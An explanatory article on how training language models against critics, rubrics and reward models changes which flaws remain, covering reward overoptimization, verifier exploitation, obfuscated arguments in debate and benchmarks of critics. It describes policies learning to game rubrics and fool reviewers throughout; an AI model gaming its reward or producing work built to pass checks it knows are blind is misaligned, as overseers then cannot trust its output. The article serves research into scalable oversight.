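# How training AI models against critics changes the flaws that remain in their outputs

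## Critics as a training signal, and the flaws they comment on

Developers train large language models partly by reward. The model writes an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In a growing body of work, the score comes from a critic, which is a person or another model that points out flaws in the answer or checks it against a list. This training discourages the mistakes that critics catch but does not directly discourage those they miss, so the flaws that remain after training may differ in kind from the original flaws.

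### From scores to critics

In reinforcement learning, researchers call the model being trained the policy. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a typical training loop in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They sampled sixteen answers to each prompt from the current policy, had a judge model score them, and updated the policy with an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each answer with the others in its group and makes the better-scoring ones more probable. They then repeated the process with the updated policy. The score is the only measure of quality in this loop, so if it ignores some aspect of an answer, training can change that aspect only as a side effect of changing something else.

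Software can score work in mathematics and programming by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests. Medical advice and essays have no such check, and the older solution is to ask people to judge them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard arrangement, in which people give feedback on outcomes, a second model learns to predict that feedback, and the policy (the model being trained) trains against those predictions. A model that returns only a number is called a scorer, while a critic gives reasons. The arrangement assumes, as the paper states, that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it.

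Evaluation gets harder as outputs get longer and more expert. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) warns that people struggle to spot every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay, so a model trained on their approval may learn to write things that look good but contain errors they systematically overlook. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review answers containing code. Although the snippets were mostly short, the median review took around fifty minutes, and the contractors missed many of the bugs.

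To help human evaluators, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to criticize summaries, reasoning that it takes less work to confirm a flaw someone has pointed out than to find it. This is part of a larger scheme that Leike and colleagues had named recursive reward modelling, in which a model trained on a task that people can judge helps them judge a second model's work on a harder task. The second model then helps them judge a third, and so on.

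Leike and colleagues also warned that if the evaluators neglect one aspect of the outcome, the new model might optimize that aspect in an arbitrary and undesirable direction. To address this, they proposed another critic that reviews the evaluation plan and suggests what it leaves out.

The problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Leike and colleagues reproduce a case from Atari games, in which researchers froze a learned reward model and trained a fresh agent against it. The agent's score under the reward model climbed while its actual game score plummeted. *RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on repairing the checklists used in training, reports a similar effect in language models, where optimizing against a learned reward past a certain point lowers the reward that a better model would give. The training reward is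 the score the policy is trained to maximize. A reference judgement is a better estimate of real quality, which researchers keep out of the reward and use only for comparison. Overoptimization is the stage when the training reward still rises while the reference judgement falls.

### How a critique becomes a reward

A critique is text, and the algorithm needs a number. The conversion matters, because each way of doing it loses something different.

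A person can turn a critic's comments into a training signal. The person reads the comments along with the answer and rates the answer, and the ratings train a reward model. The critic then affects the policy only through what it gets the person to notice or believe. McAleese and colleagues had this use in mind, but they assumed that the assisted ratings would lead to a better policy. They wrote that the ideal experiment would train one policy with critique-assisted ratings and one with unassisted ratings, then compare the two, but they found it too expensive. They also noted that their assumption might fail because critics may remove some human biases from the ratings and introduce new, consistent ones.

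Models can also produce the reward without a human. One model lists flaws, another checks whether each flaw is real, and the policy's reward falls as more flaws are confirmed. The check is needed because critic models invent flaws, and a policy learns nothing useful from being penalized for imaginary bugs. Saunders and colleagues built a similar checker, a model that reads a question, an answer and a critique and returns yes or no on whether the critique is valid and helpful, but they did not use it to reward a policy.

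With a rubric, somebody writes the criticisms in advance, as a list of separate criteria for one task. In the work of Gunjal and colleagues a language model wrote between 7 and 20 criteria for each prompt, usually with a reference answer in front of it. In one version of their method a judge model then marked every criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met:

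$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which they phrased positively ("the response avoids misinformation"). *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula and calls the marking model the verifier. Rubrics have spread because they extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a checkable answer, as the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes, and because a developer can read the reward line by line.

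### A feverish baby

McAleese and colleagues trained a critic that writes comments, each attached to a quoted section of the answer. These comments illustrate local critiques, which are criticisms that can be attached to one identifiable place in an output, such as a false sentence or a line with a bug. A non-local flaw is one that no single passage contains, such as an omission, a misleading framing or a poor overall strategy.

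Suppose a parent writes "My baby has a fever" and the model replies with the following invented answer.

> Fever is a common response to infection, and most fevers in young children come from viruses and pass within a few days. It helps to offer feeds often, since a feverish baby loses more fluid than usual, and to dress the baby in light layers and keep the room comfortable. A digital thermometer is more reliable than a hand on the forehead. Sponging with cold water is best avoided because it can make a baby shiver.

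Every sentence in the answer is true or sound, but the answer could still do serious harm because it doesn't tell the parent when a baby's fever needs a doctor urgently.

The framing is a separate fault. "Most fevers pass" is true in general, but a calm opening followed by four calm tips suggests that this baby's fever will pass too. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) includes a real case among its sample question-and-answer pairs. A parent reports that a son's temperature has dropped to 93.8°F after a fever, and the answer repeatedly says not to worry. The paper lists the problem as repeated reassurance that may delay urgent assessment. This case isolates the framing fault less clearly than the invented example, since a critic could also dispute some of the reassuring sentences individually.

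The reply's strategy is also wrong, because it treats the message as a request for home-care tips. A nurse on a telephone line would first ask how old the baby is, how high the temperature is and how the baby is behaving, then decide what to say based on the answers. Rubrics can encourage this kind of mistake. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), a paper on rubric writing, describes a user who asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarizing an economics article in Spanish. A rubric based only on the literal request rewards lists of beginner vocabulary.

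Correcting or deleting any single sentence of the fever answer would not repair it. Cutting the first sentence softens the framing but doesn't fix the omission, and replacing the thermometer tip with a better one doesn't change the plan. Repairing the answer requires adding something, reordering the whole or starting again, so a critic that works by quoting passages has nothing to quote.

The answer is even harder to fault if it includes the missing advice, correctly worded, but only after several screens of tips on clothing and fluids. A frightened parent may never reach that advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the source of the fever prompt, reports a similar reply from a policy trained on rubrics. The reply was very long and failed both of the physician-written criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in verbose text.

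### Why "local" is a matter of degree

Critics can notice non-local flaws, including omissions. A good critic can write "the answer never says when to call a doctor", which is specific, checkable and easy to act on. Similarly, a sample critique in Saunders and colleagues objects that a summary of a story's setting should mention that the setting is a video game. Developers can also instruct a judge to look for gaps, as the grading prompt in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) does for missing clinical information and ignored warning signs. In the prompt's sample case, a woman who is 34 weeks pregnant has itching hands and feet, and a chatbot tells her that the itching is common and suggests moisturizer. The reply receives the lowest possible grade because it omits cholestasis of pregnancy, a condition that can cause stillbirth.

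Noticing an omission is harder for a critic than challenging a false sentence, because there is no sentence to start from and the critic has to work out what a good answer would contain. Flaws spread across a whole output are probably harder still. McAleese and colleagues say they did not study these, and note that real bugs can span many lines of a program and be difficult to locate or explain.

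A rubric can turn an omission into a checklist item, but only if its writer foresees the omission. "States when to seek urgent care" is as easy to check as any factual criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is much harder to list all the ways an answer can become misleading, bloated or overconfident than to list the facts and disclaimers it should contain.

Including a criterion for the omission may not be enough either, because the rubric adds up the scores. An invented rubric for the fever question, using the weights of Gunjal and colleagues, could have five criteria: when to seek urgent care (essential, 1.0), fluids (important, 0.7), how to measure the temperature (important, 0.7), clothing (optional, 0.3) and no false statements (pitfall, 0.9). The sample answer above meets every criterion except urgent care and scores 2.6 out of 3.6, or 0.72. A two-sentence reply that only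 says, correctly, when to seek urgent care scores 1.9 out of 3.6, or 0.53. Training would favour the answer without the warning even though the verifier judged both answers correctly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this effect compensation.

Locality and detectability are different properties, since a critic may well miss an obscure bug in a single line but catch a glaring omission, which is non-local. Detectability matters for training because only detected flaws reduce the reward. Non-local flaws are relevant because they are the most likely candidates for flaws that critics miss, but whether critics do miss them needs to be measured for each critic.

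### Three versions of the claim

People who warn that critics leave bad flaws behind may mean any of three mechanisms. In concentration, training removes the flaws critics detect, so the flaws they can't detect make up a larger share of what remains. In substitution, effort or length shifts to the qualities critics check, and the unchecked qualities get worse. In exploitation, training finds outputs that the critic wrongly rates as good.

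Concentration alone can occur while every answer gets better. A policy that stops making false statements about fever but still omits the urgent-care advice has improved, even though all its remaining flaws are now omissions. Substitution and exploitation, however, can increase the number of undetectable flaws. Whether outputs then get worse overall depends on how much training improved them in other ways. In their experiments, Mahmoud and colleagues similarly distinguish verifier errors, which are exploitation, from gaps in the rubric, which are closer to substitution.

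Some researchers hold the outputs fixed, plant or collect flaws in them, and count which ones a critic finds. Others train a policy on a critic's reward and use a reference judgement to compare it with the untrained model. Other studies use human evaluators, and some evidence comes from observing released models, although outsiders cannot rerun their training with a different reward. Testing a critic on fixed outputs can reveal a blind spot, but finding out how that blind spot affects a policy requires a training run.

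## Why selection changes which flaws remain

Training on a critic's reward selects against the flaws the critic penalizes. This may only change the mix of flaws, or it may make answers worse, depending on how the policy avoids the penalties. A few invented examples are enough to show the difference.

### Removing what the critic catches

Suppose a batch of answers contains 80 local flaws and 20 non-local ones, and the critic catches 90% of the local flaws and 10% of the non-local ones. If training removes every flaw the critic catches and changes nothing else, 8 local flaws and 18 non-local ones remain. The non-local share rises from 20% to 69%.

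This is concentration, and the answers have improved a lot. The total number of flaws fell by 74%, and there are fewer of each kind. If a non-local flaw does five times the damage of a local one, total damage also falls, from 180 units to 98.

However, the critic is now a less reliable measure of quality. It caught 74% of the original flaws, but it would catch only about 35% of the flaws in fresh answers with the new 8-to-18 mix. A developer who measured progress by counting the flaws the critic reports would see a drop from 74 to about 9, or 88%, which overstates the real improvement. A critic that always misses the same flaws would find none of the 26 that remain.

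If the critic catches a fraction $p$ of local flaws and $q$ of non-local ones, then

$$\frac{\text{non-local left}}{\text{local left}} = \frac{\text{non-local before}}{\text{local before}} \times \frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

In the example, the last factor is 0.9/0.1, or 9. A critic that caught 90% of both kinds of flaw would leave the mix unchanged, and one that caught omissions more often than false sentences would shift it the other way. The remaining flaws therefore become concentrated in one kind whenever the critic's catch rates are unequal. Improving the critic where it is already strong increases the imbalance. With a local catch rate of 99%, non-local flaws would make up 96% of those remaining, although the answers would be even better.

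### Ten units of effort

The example assumes that training can remove a flaw without making anything else worse. In practice, an answer's length and the reader's patience are limited, so improving one thing can leave less room for another.

Suppose a policy has 10 units of effort. It spends $a$ units on a quality the critic checks, such as the accuracy of each sentence, and the remaining $b = 10 - a$ on one the critic doesn't check, such as whether the advice comes in a sensible order. The real value of the answer is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, so early units of effort on each quality help more than later ones. The reward is only $\sqrt{a}$.

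| Effort on checked quality | Effort on unchecked quality | Reward | Unchecked quality | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 0 | 3.16 |

The reward rises throughout. Real value rises at first because the policy started with too little of the checked quality. It peaks at the even split, returns to its starting level at $a = 8$ and ends well below that level. The unchecked quality gets worse from the first step. So between $a = 2$ and $a = 5$, the answers improve overall while the flaws the critic can't detect get worse.

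The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the classic analysis of this problem in 1991. Their core result, as Wang and Huang summarize it in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), is that people paid for several tasks shift effort from the hard-to-measure ones to the easy-to-measure ones. The result depends on whether the tasks are substitutes or complements. In such models, according to *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026), tasks are substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost. A fixed budget of ten units makes the two qualities substitutes.

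Wang and Huang apply this to AI training. In their model an answer has $N$ qualities, the evaluation covers only $K$ of them, total effort is limited, and each quality improves with effort at a diminishing rate. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 describes how far the reward drives the policy's behaviour, as opposed to preferences it has already absorbed from its developer. The policy then behaves as if each quality had the weight

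$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers quality } i \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

where $w_i$ is the quality's true importance and $r_i$ is its weight in the reward. Wang and Huang prove that every uncovered quality receives less effort than it would under the ideal division, provided the policy puts some effort into everything. In the ten-unit example, with all the weights set to 1, $\lambda = 0$ gives the even split and $\lambda = 1$ puts all the effort into the checked quality. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the policy settles at $a = 8$, no better and no worse than where it started.

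This theorem compares the trained policy with an ideal one, not with the untrained policy, which may have been further from the ideal, so it can't show that training did harm. Wang and Huang also argue that a single overall score is the worst kind of evaluation because it gives the policy only one number. That seems wrong, because the result depends on which qualities affect the number. In the ten-unit example, a reward of $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$ is a single number and would lead the policy to the best split.

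Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, reach a stronger conclusion from stronger assumptions. A person values several attributes of the world, and a robot tries to maximize a proxy that includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but every attribute draws on a shared resource and has a minimum value. If the process converges, every attribute left out of the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resource on an included attribute, and raise the proxy further.

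Ending at the floor isn't necessarily bad, so they add a theorem about when the loss can exceed any given limit. Roughly, it requires that changing the world too far in any direction is either infeasible or undesirable, and that at least one attribute left out of the proxy has a low enough floor. They illustrate this with a recommendation system that people value for its advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and effect on community well-being. When the proxy included only revenue and engagement quality, total value rose, levelled off and then fell. Every other pair of attributes they tried also ended with a net loss.

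In the philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only if a floor is low enough, and too strong because it excludes every case with a limit to how bad things can get, even though proxies can fail in those cases too. Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some unmentioned feature starts above its floor and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the starting state. The ten-unit example meets this condition because the best possible value with nothing spent on the unchecked quality is 3.16, below the starting 4.24.

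A weaker starting policy might not meet this condition. Suppose an untrained policy wastes most of its effort and has only $a = 2$ and $b = 2$, for a value of 2.83. Training that raised $a$ to 10 and lowered $b$ to zero would still improve its answers, raising the value to 3.16. So a training reward that could harm a good model could still help a poor one.

### Selecting for the critic's mistakes

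In both examples the critic judged correctly whatever it noticed. Real critics also give good marks to bad work. Write the reward as $R = V + e$, where $V$ is the real value of an output and $e$ is the critic's error. Outputs with high rewards tend to have high value, but they also tend to have errors in their favour. If $V$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed, the expected value of an output with reward $r$ is

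$$E[V \mid R = r] = E[V] + \frac{\mathrm{var}(V)}{\mathrm{var}(V) + \mathrm{var}(e)}\,(r - E[R])$$

If the value and the error have equal variances, an output that scores 4 points above average is expected to be only 2 points better than average. If the error has three times the variance of the value, the expected gain is 1 point. The gain in reward is larger than the expected gain in value, but in this model selecting for higher reward never lowers the expected value.

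Rare, large errors in a critic's scores can make stricter selection produce worse outputs. Suppose real value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the critic is exact except that one output in 1,000 contains a trick that adds 10 points to its score. Outputs scoring above 2 have an average value of 2.27, because most of them are good. Outputs scoring above 4 have an average value of only 0.13, close to the mean of 0 for all outputs. Only about three outputs in 100,000 score that high without the trick, so those with the trick outnumber them by roughly thirty to one.

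Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of value, and value has a much lighter tail, then selecting for ever higher reward eventually yields outputs of average value. If the error is independent of value and its tail is light enough, value keeps rising as long as better outputs exist. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise find that whether overoptimizing a measure is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal.

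A common safeguard also fails when rewards are heavy-tailed. Developers often penalize a policy for moving away from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence, which is small when two models give similar probabilities to the same outputs. Kwa and colleagues show that with a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small divergence by very occasionally producing enormously overrated outputs. For example, one answer in 10,000 with a reward of a million adds 100 to the average and leaves the rest of the policy's behaviour almost unchanged.

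They then tested two open reward models on 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the results looked light-tailed, one was ambiguous, and a search for strings with extreme scores found little. A rubric score that can't exceed 1, like that of Gunjal and colleagues, has no heavy tail, so the catastrophic result can't apply to it. But a policy can still learn a trick that earns the maximum score.

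Independence is probably the weaker assumption. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it seems to fail in practice, and they give an example in which the critic is noisy about middling outputs and exact about all others. Its errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores still go almost entirely to middling outputs that the critic overrated, so even very strict selection doesn't find excellent ones. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and reaches a similar conclusion. In one of its cases, large errors tend to accompany low value, and optimizing the measure drives the goal toward zero. A lighter tail makes this decline faster.

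### How far a policy can move before it gets worse

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the rise and fall directly, using models from the GPT-3 generation. Buying enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on this "gold" model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored the policies' answers.

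They tried two methods. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell as optimization continued. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

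Here $\alpha$ reflects the initial gain and $\beta$ reflects how quickly it turns into a loss, with separate values for each method. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from experiments with $n$ up to 1,000, then tested its predictions for $n$ up to 60,000. A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts as the reference.

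Under the formula for independent normal errors, the gold score can't fall, so something else must have caused the decline. Gao and colleagues mainly blame outputs that differ from the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, which fits this explanation. A larger policy didn't overoptimize more than a smaller one, although Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

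This setup has a large gap as a test of which flaws remain, because it doesn't count an omission that both the gold model and the proxy miss. The curves measure how far a policy exploits differences between the small proxy's scores and the large gold model's, so they can't show damage to qualities that neither model scores.

### A flaw that nobody can locate

A critic can know that an output contains a flaw and still be unable to find it. The clearest case is debate, a proposed training method in which two models argue before a judge and criticize each other. In one version, debater A supports a claim by splitting it into smaller claims. Debater B picks one that it thinks is false, A splits that one further, and they continue until the judge can check the remaining claim. This works only if B can find the false claim.

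In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a way debate can fail, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. Everyone can know that an argument is wrong while nobody, including the debater who made it, can find the mistake. In the standard example, which Barnes gave, debater A wants to convince the judge that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A divides the possible smaller factors into a million ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The opponent, B, can run a quick test which shows that the number isn't prime, but finding the false claim would mean factoring the number, which neither debater can do in a reasonable time. If the rules require B to name the faulty step, A will probably win.

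The flaw here is confined to a single false claim, but a critic that has to quote the faulty passage can't report the flaw if it can't find that claim. A critic allowed to say "this conclusion is false, though I can't find the error" would do better. A reward based only on located errors would let arguments like this one through, and training could make them more common.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose that B, now the estimator, give each smaller claim a probability instead of picking out the false one. The probabilities only have to be good enough that A, the prover, can't tell them from the true ones with the computing power it has. A prover that can't locate its own planted error then can't use it against B.

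They prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. The main assumption is stability, meaning roughly that small errors about the smaller claims don't overturn the main conclusion. If A obfuscates again one level down, B's probability for a claim may be off by up to $1/q^2$, where $q$ is the number of claims, so the errors can add up to $1/q$ in total. A conclusion that rests on broad support can tolerate errors of that size. In the prime-number argument, a single false range reverses the answer, so an honest prover would need a different argument. The theorem also covers only debaters who play well, and doesn't establish whether training would produce them.

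### Correct papers, wrong conclusion

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute apply the concern about selection to AI safety research in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research needed to decide whether the next AI system is safe. The end product is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. They assume that the agents aren't trying to sabotage the research.

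Much of this research has no clear standard of correctness, and people often misjudge it in systematic ways. For example, it can be unclear whether an experiment on a small model made to misbehave reveals much about a large one. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training agents on human approval of such work will concentrate the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They add that agents may make mistakes unlike human ones and produce so much work that reviewers rush. They support the argument with examples of current models failing on hard tasks, but report no experiment of their own.

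This is partly the concentration argument, which by itself implies that automated research gets better as it gets harder to check. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest that AI research could contain more errors after human review than comparable human research. Concentration doesn't support that claim about the number of errors, which has to rest on one of their other reasons, or on substitution or exploitation.

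They also describe failures in which every individual piece of work is correct. Suppose ten papers each report evidence that a new system is safe, with honest statements of uncertainty. Each has a 10% chance of being misleading, and the safety conclusion is wrong only if all ten are. If the papers are independent, the chance that the conclusion is wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false, the chance is at least one in twenty. The mistake of treating the papers as independent is a non-local flaw in the strictest sense, because it isn't in any of the ten papers. A reviewer could check every paper and find nothing wrong.

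When work is too hard to judge, researchers usually break it into parts that people can judge, as in debate or the recursive reward modelling of Leike and colleagues. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this helps only if someone can combine the judgements of the parts into a judgement of the whole. Debate does so by treating the whole as a deductive argument, where the conclusion follows if the parts are correct. But a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another in ways nobody has fully mapped, and Bowkis and colleagues know of no method that handles this well.

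### What could break the argument

Flaws may share a cause. A policy might both state false facts about fever and omit the urgent-care advice because it has little knowledge of fever in infants. Training against the false statements could then add knowledge that also fixes the omission. Wang and Huang accept that effort on checked qualities can improve related unchecked ones, but argue that this weakens the distortion without removing it.

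How much a shared cause helps depends on the size of the spillover. In the ten-unit example, suppose each unit spent on the checked quality also counts as half a unit spent on the unchecked one. Real value then rises throughout, from 4.41 at $a = 2$ to 5.40 at $a = 10$, even though the unchecked quality still declines. If the spillover is only a tenth of a unit, real value ends below where it started. In the example with 100 flaws, keeping the non-local share at 20% would require training to remove 90% of the non-local flaws as well, nearly all of them without the critic's help. So a shared cause can easily prevent overall harm, but the spillover has to be almost complete to keep the non-local share from rising. Training also has to fix the shared cause rather than satisfy the critic in some narrower way, such as leaving out any statement the critic might dispute.

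Developers can also stop early. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on KL divergence acted much like stopping sooner, and in the ten-unit example any stopping point between $a = 2$ and $a = 8$ leaves the answers better than before. Neth similarly recommends optimizing a proxy until things start getting worse, then stopping and looking for a better one. This requires somebody to notice the decline. The training reward won't show it, because the reward is still rising, and a reference judge with the critic's blind spots won't detect it either. Stopping early also doesn't avoid concentration, which begins with the first flaws removed. Halfway through the removals in the example with 100 flaws, the non-local share has already reached 30%.

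A third possibility is that critics improve along with the policy. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of retraining reward models during training. If the policy covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$. This estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from stage to stage, that the stage distances sum to $d$, and that the gold model provides fresh labels. Retraining therefore can't fix flaws that the gold model misses.

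Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly changing the proxy can bring steady improvement if each new proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most, the robot doesn't waste resources, and it moves slowly enough for the person to react. A related scheme of theirs also holds every unmentioned attribute fixed. Neth objects that this scheme requires somebody to measure how much each attribute matters at every stage. People use proxies because they can't do that.

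A new critic helps most if it catches flaws that the previous one misses. In the first example, 8 local and 18 non-local flaws were left. A second critic with the same catch rates, whose misses are independent of the first critic's, would leave about 17 flaws, 95% of them non-local. If its rates were reversed, so that it caught 10% of local flaws and 90% of non-local ones, it would leave 9, a fifth of them non-local. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems with shared weights and training data are likely to make correlated mistakes, so a critic built from the same model as its predecessor may miss many of the same flaws.

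## Tests of critics on fixed outputs

The concentration argument depends on critics catching some kinds of flaw more often than others. Tests on fixed outputs measure these differences before any policy has adapted to the critic.

### Critics that beat paid reviewers

In the first large test, Saunders and colleagues asked people to find flaws in short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Some reviewers worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from a language model, which they could adopt or edit. The assisted reviewers wrote about 50% more critiques. When a model had written the summary, they found something to criticize in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for unassisted reviewers.

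The experiment also included deliberately misleading summaries, whose writers had recorded the flaw they hid, to test whether longer lists of complaints just meant more nitpicking. Assisted reviewers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted reviewers. The summary writers judged about the same share of critiques from each group to be valid.

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues used planted flaws to train a critic as well as test it. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT, described the bug, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on those rankings and trained the critic, CriticGPT, against it. The planted bug gave the contractors something definite to look for in each critique, and critics trained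 without such bugs did much worse.

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

Both critics are now outdated. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had newer models judge whether short programs were correct. They scored the models by F1, which is 1 only if a model accepts every correct program and rejects every incorrect one. With a small amount of reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored 0.92 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.96.

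### Recognizing a flaw and naming it

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. Saunders and colleagues tested for this by having a model write two answers to the same question, then comparing two ways of choosing between them. The first used the model's estimate of how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. The second used the model's written critiques, and a person judged whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was.

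For summaries, choosing answers by the model's estimates gave better results than choosing by its critiques, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. Results on simpler tasks were mixed, with critiques doing better on addition and reading comprehension. The gap on summaries may overstate what the model knew about specific flaws, because Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognize the style of a writer whose answers tend to be weak.

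Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, found a similar gap in models from late 2024 and early 2025. They gave the models long solutions to expert-level problems and asked whether each solution was flawed and, if so, where it went wrong. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but much worse at identifying the error.

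Model performance varied by subject. Almost every model did better on difficult medical questions than an individual clinician, who identified the recorded error in 34% of flawed answers. Every model did far worse than a human expert on arguments about the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language, where the expert identified 87% of the errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) added newer models in the conference version of the paper, and Claude Opus 4 did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the medical, science and mathematics problems.

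Flaws were harder to identify when the conclusion was right. In one set of tests, which used arguments about whether a program worked, human experts identified the recorded flaw 60% of the time when the verdict was wrong, but only 26% of the time when bad reasoning led to the right verdict. The models' scores also fell. Recchia and colleagues caution that experts may simply disagree about what is wrong with arguments of the second kind. Still, the fever answer in the first section resembles the harder case, since it has no false conclusion to alert a critic.

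### Flaws with an address

*FindTheFlaws* has five datasets, and experts marked the errors in them in different ways.

| Dataset | Material | What the experts recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | Solutions to mathematics and science problems | The first wrong step |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Solutions to graduate-level science questions | The first wrong step |
| Adversarial MedQA | Answers to difficult medical exam questions | A description of what is wrong |
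| CELS | Arguments about law, surgery and Lojban | A verdict on each sentence |
| Python650 | Arguments about whether a program works | A description of what is wrong, with quotations |

Marking the step where a solution goes wrong makes it easy to check whether a critic found the error, but it favours errors confined to one step. For the graduate-level science questions, Recchia and colleagues told their experts that each flawed solution needed an unambiguous first error, ideally one that other experts would place at the same step. This rules out solutions that take the wrong approach without making an error in any particular step.

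Sentence-by-sentence marking has a similar problem. The CELS reviewers could mark a sentence as true but misleading, so the dataset can include some framing flaws. But if an argument about surgery left out the most important risk, reviewers could still mark every sentence correct. Recchia and colleagues also excluded sentences on which the experts disagreed, which came to 479 of the 2,383 sentences about surgery. Identifying misleading emphasis takes more judgement than identifying factual errors, so sentences with misleading emphasis were probably overrepresented among those excluded.

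The bugs used to train and test CriticGPT have the same bias, since McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread over many lines. High scores on tests like these are therefore weak evidence that a critic can find omissions or poor overall plans.

### One fact wrong or one fact missing

A fair comparison of how critics handle wrong and missing content needs texts that are otherwise the same. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made such texts from clinical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Some doctors now use AI systems to draft notes from consultations, and a second model, the judge, can check the draft against the transcript. The researchers checked and repaired a set of notes, then made flawed copies with one change each. In the main test, 293 copies had a fact removed and 202 had something added or altered.

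The test covered eight versions of the judge, which differed in whether they also looked for missing information, whether they gave a score or a yes-or-no verdict, and whether they were run once or eight times. A version succeeded on a pair if it rated the flawed copy below the original. Ties counted as half a success, so guessing would give 50%. The versions succeeded on 79% to 94% of the pairs with added or altered content, but on only 50% to 63% of the pairs with a missing fact. Even the version that did best on omissions, which was told to look for them, succeeded on only 63%, compared with 94% for added or altered content.

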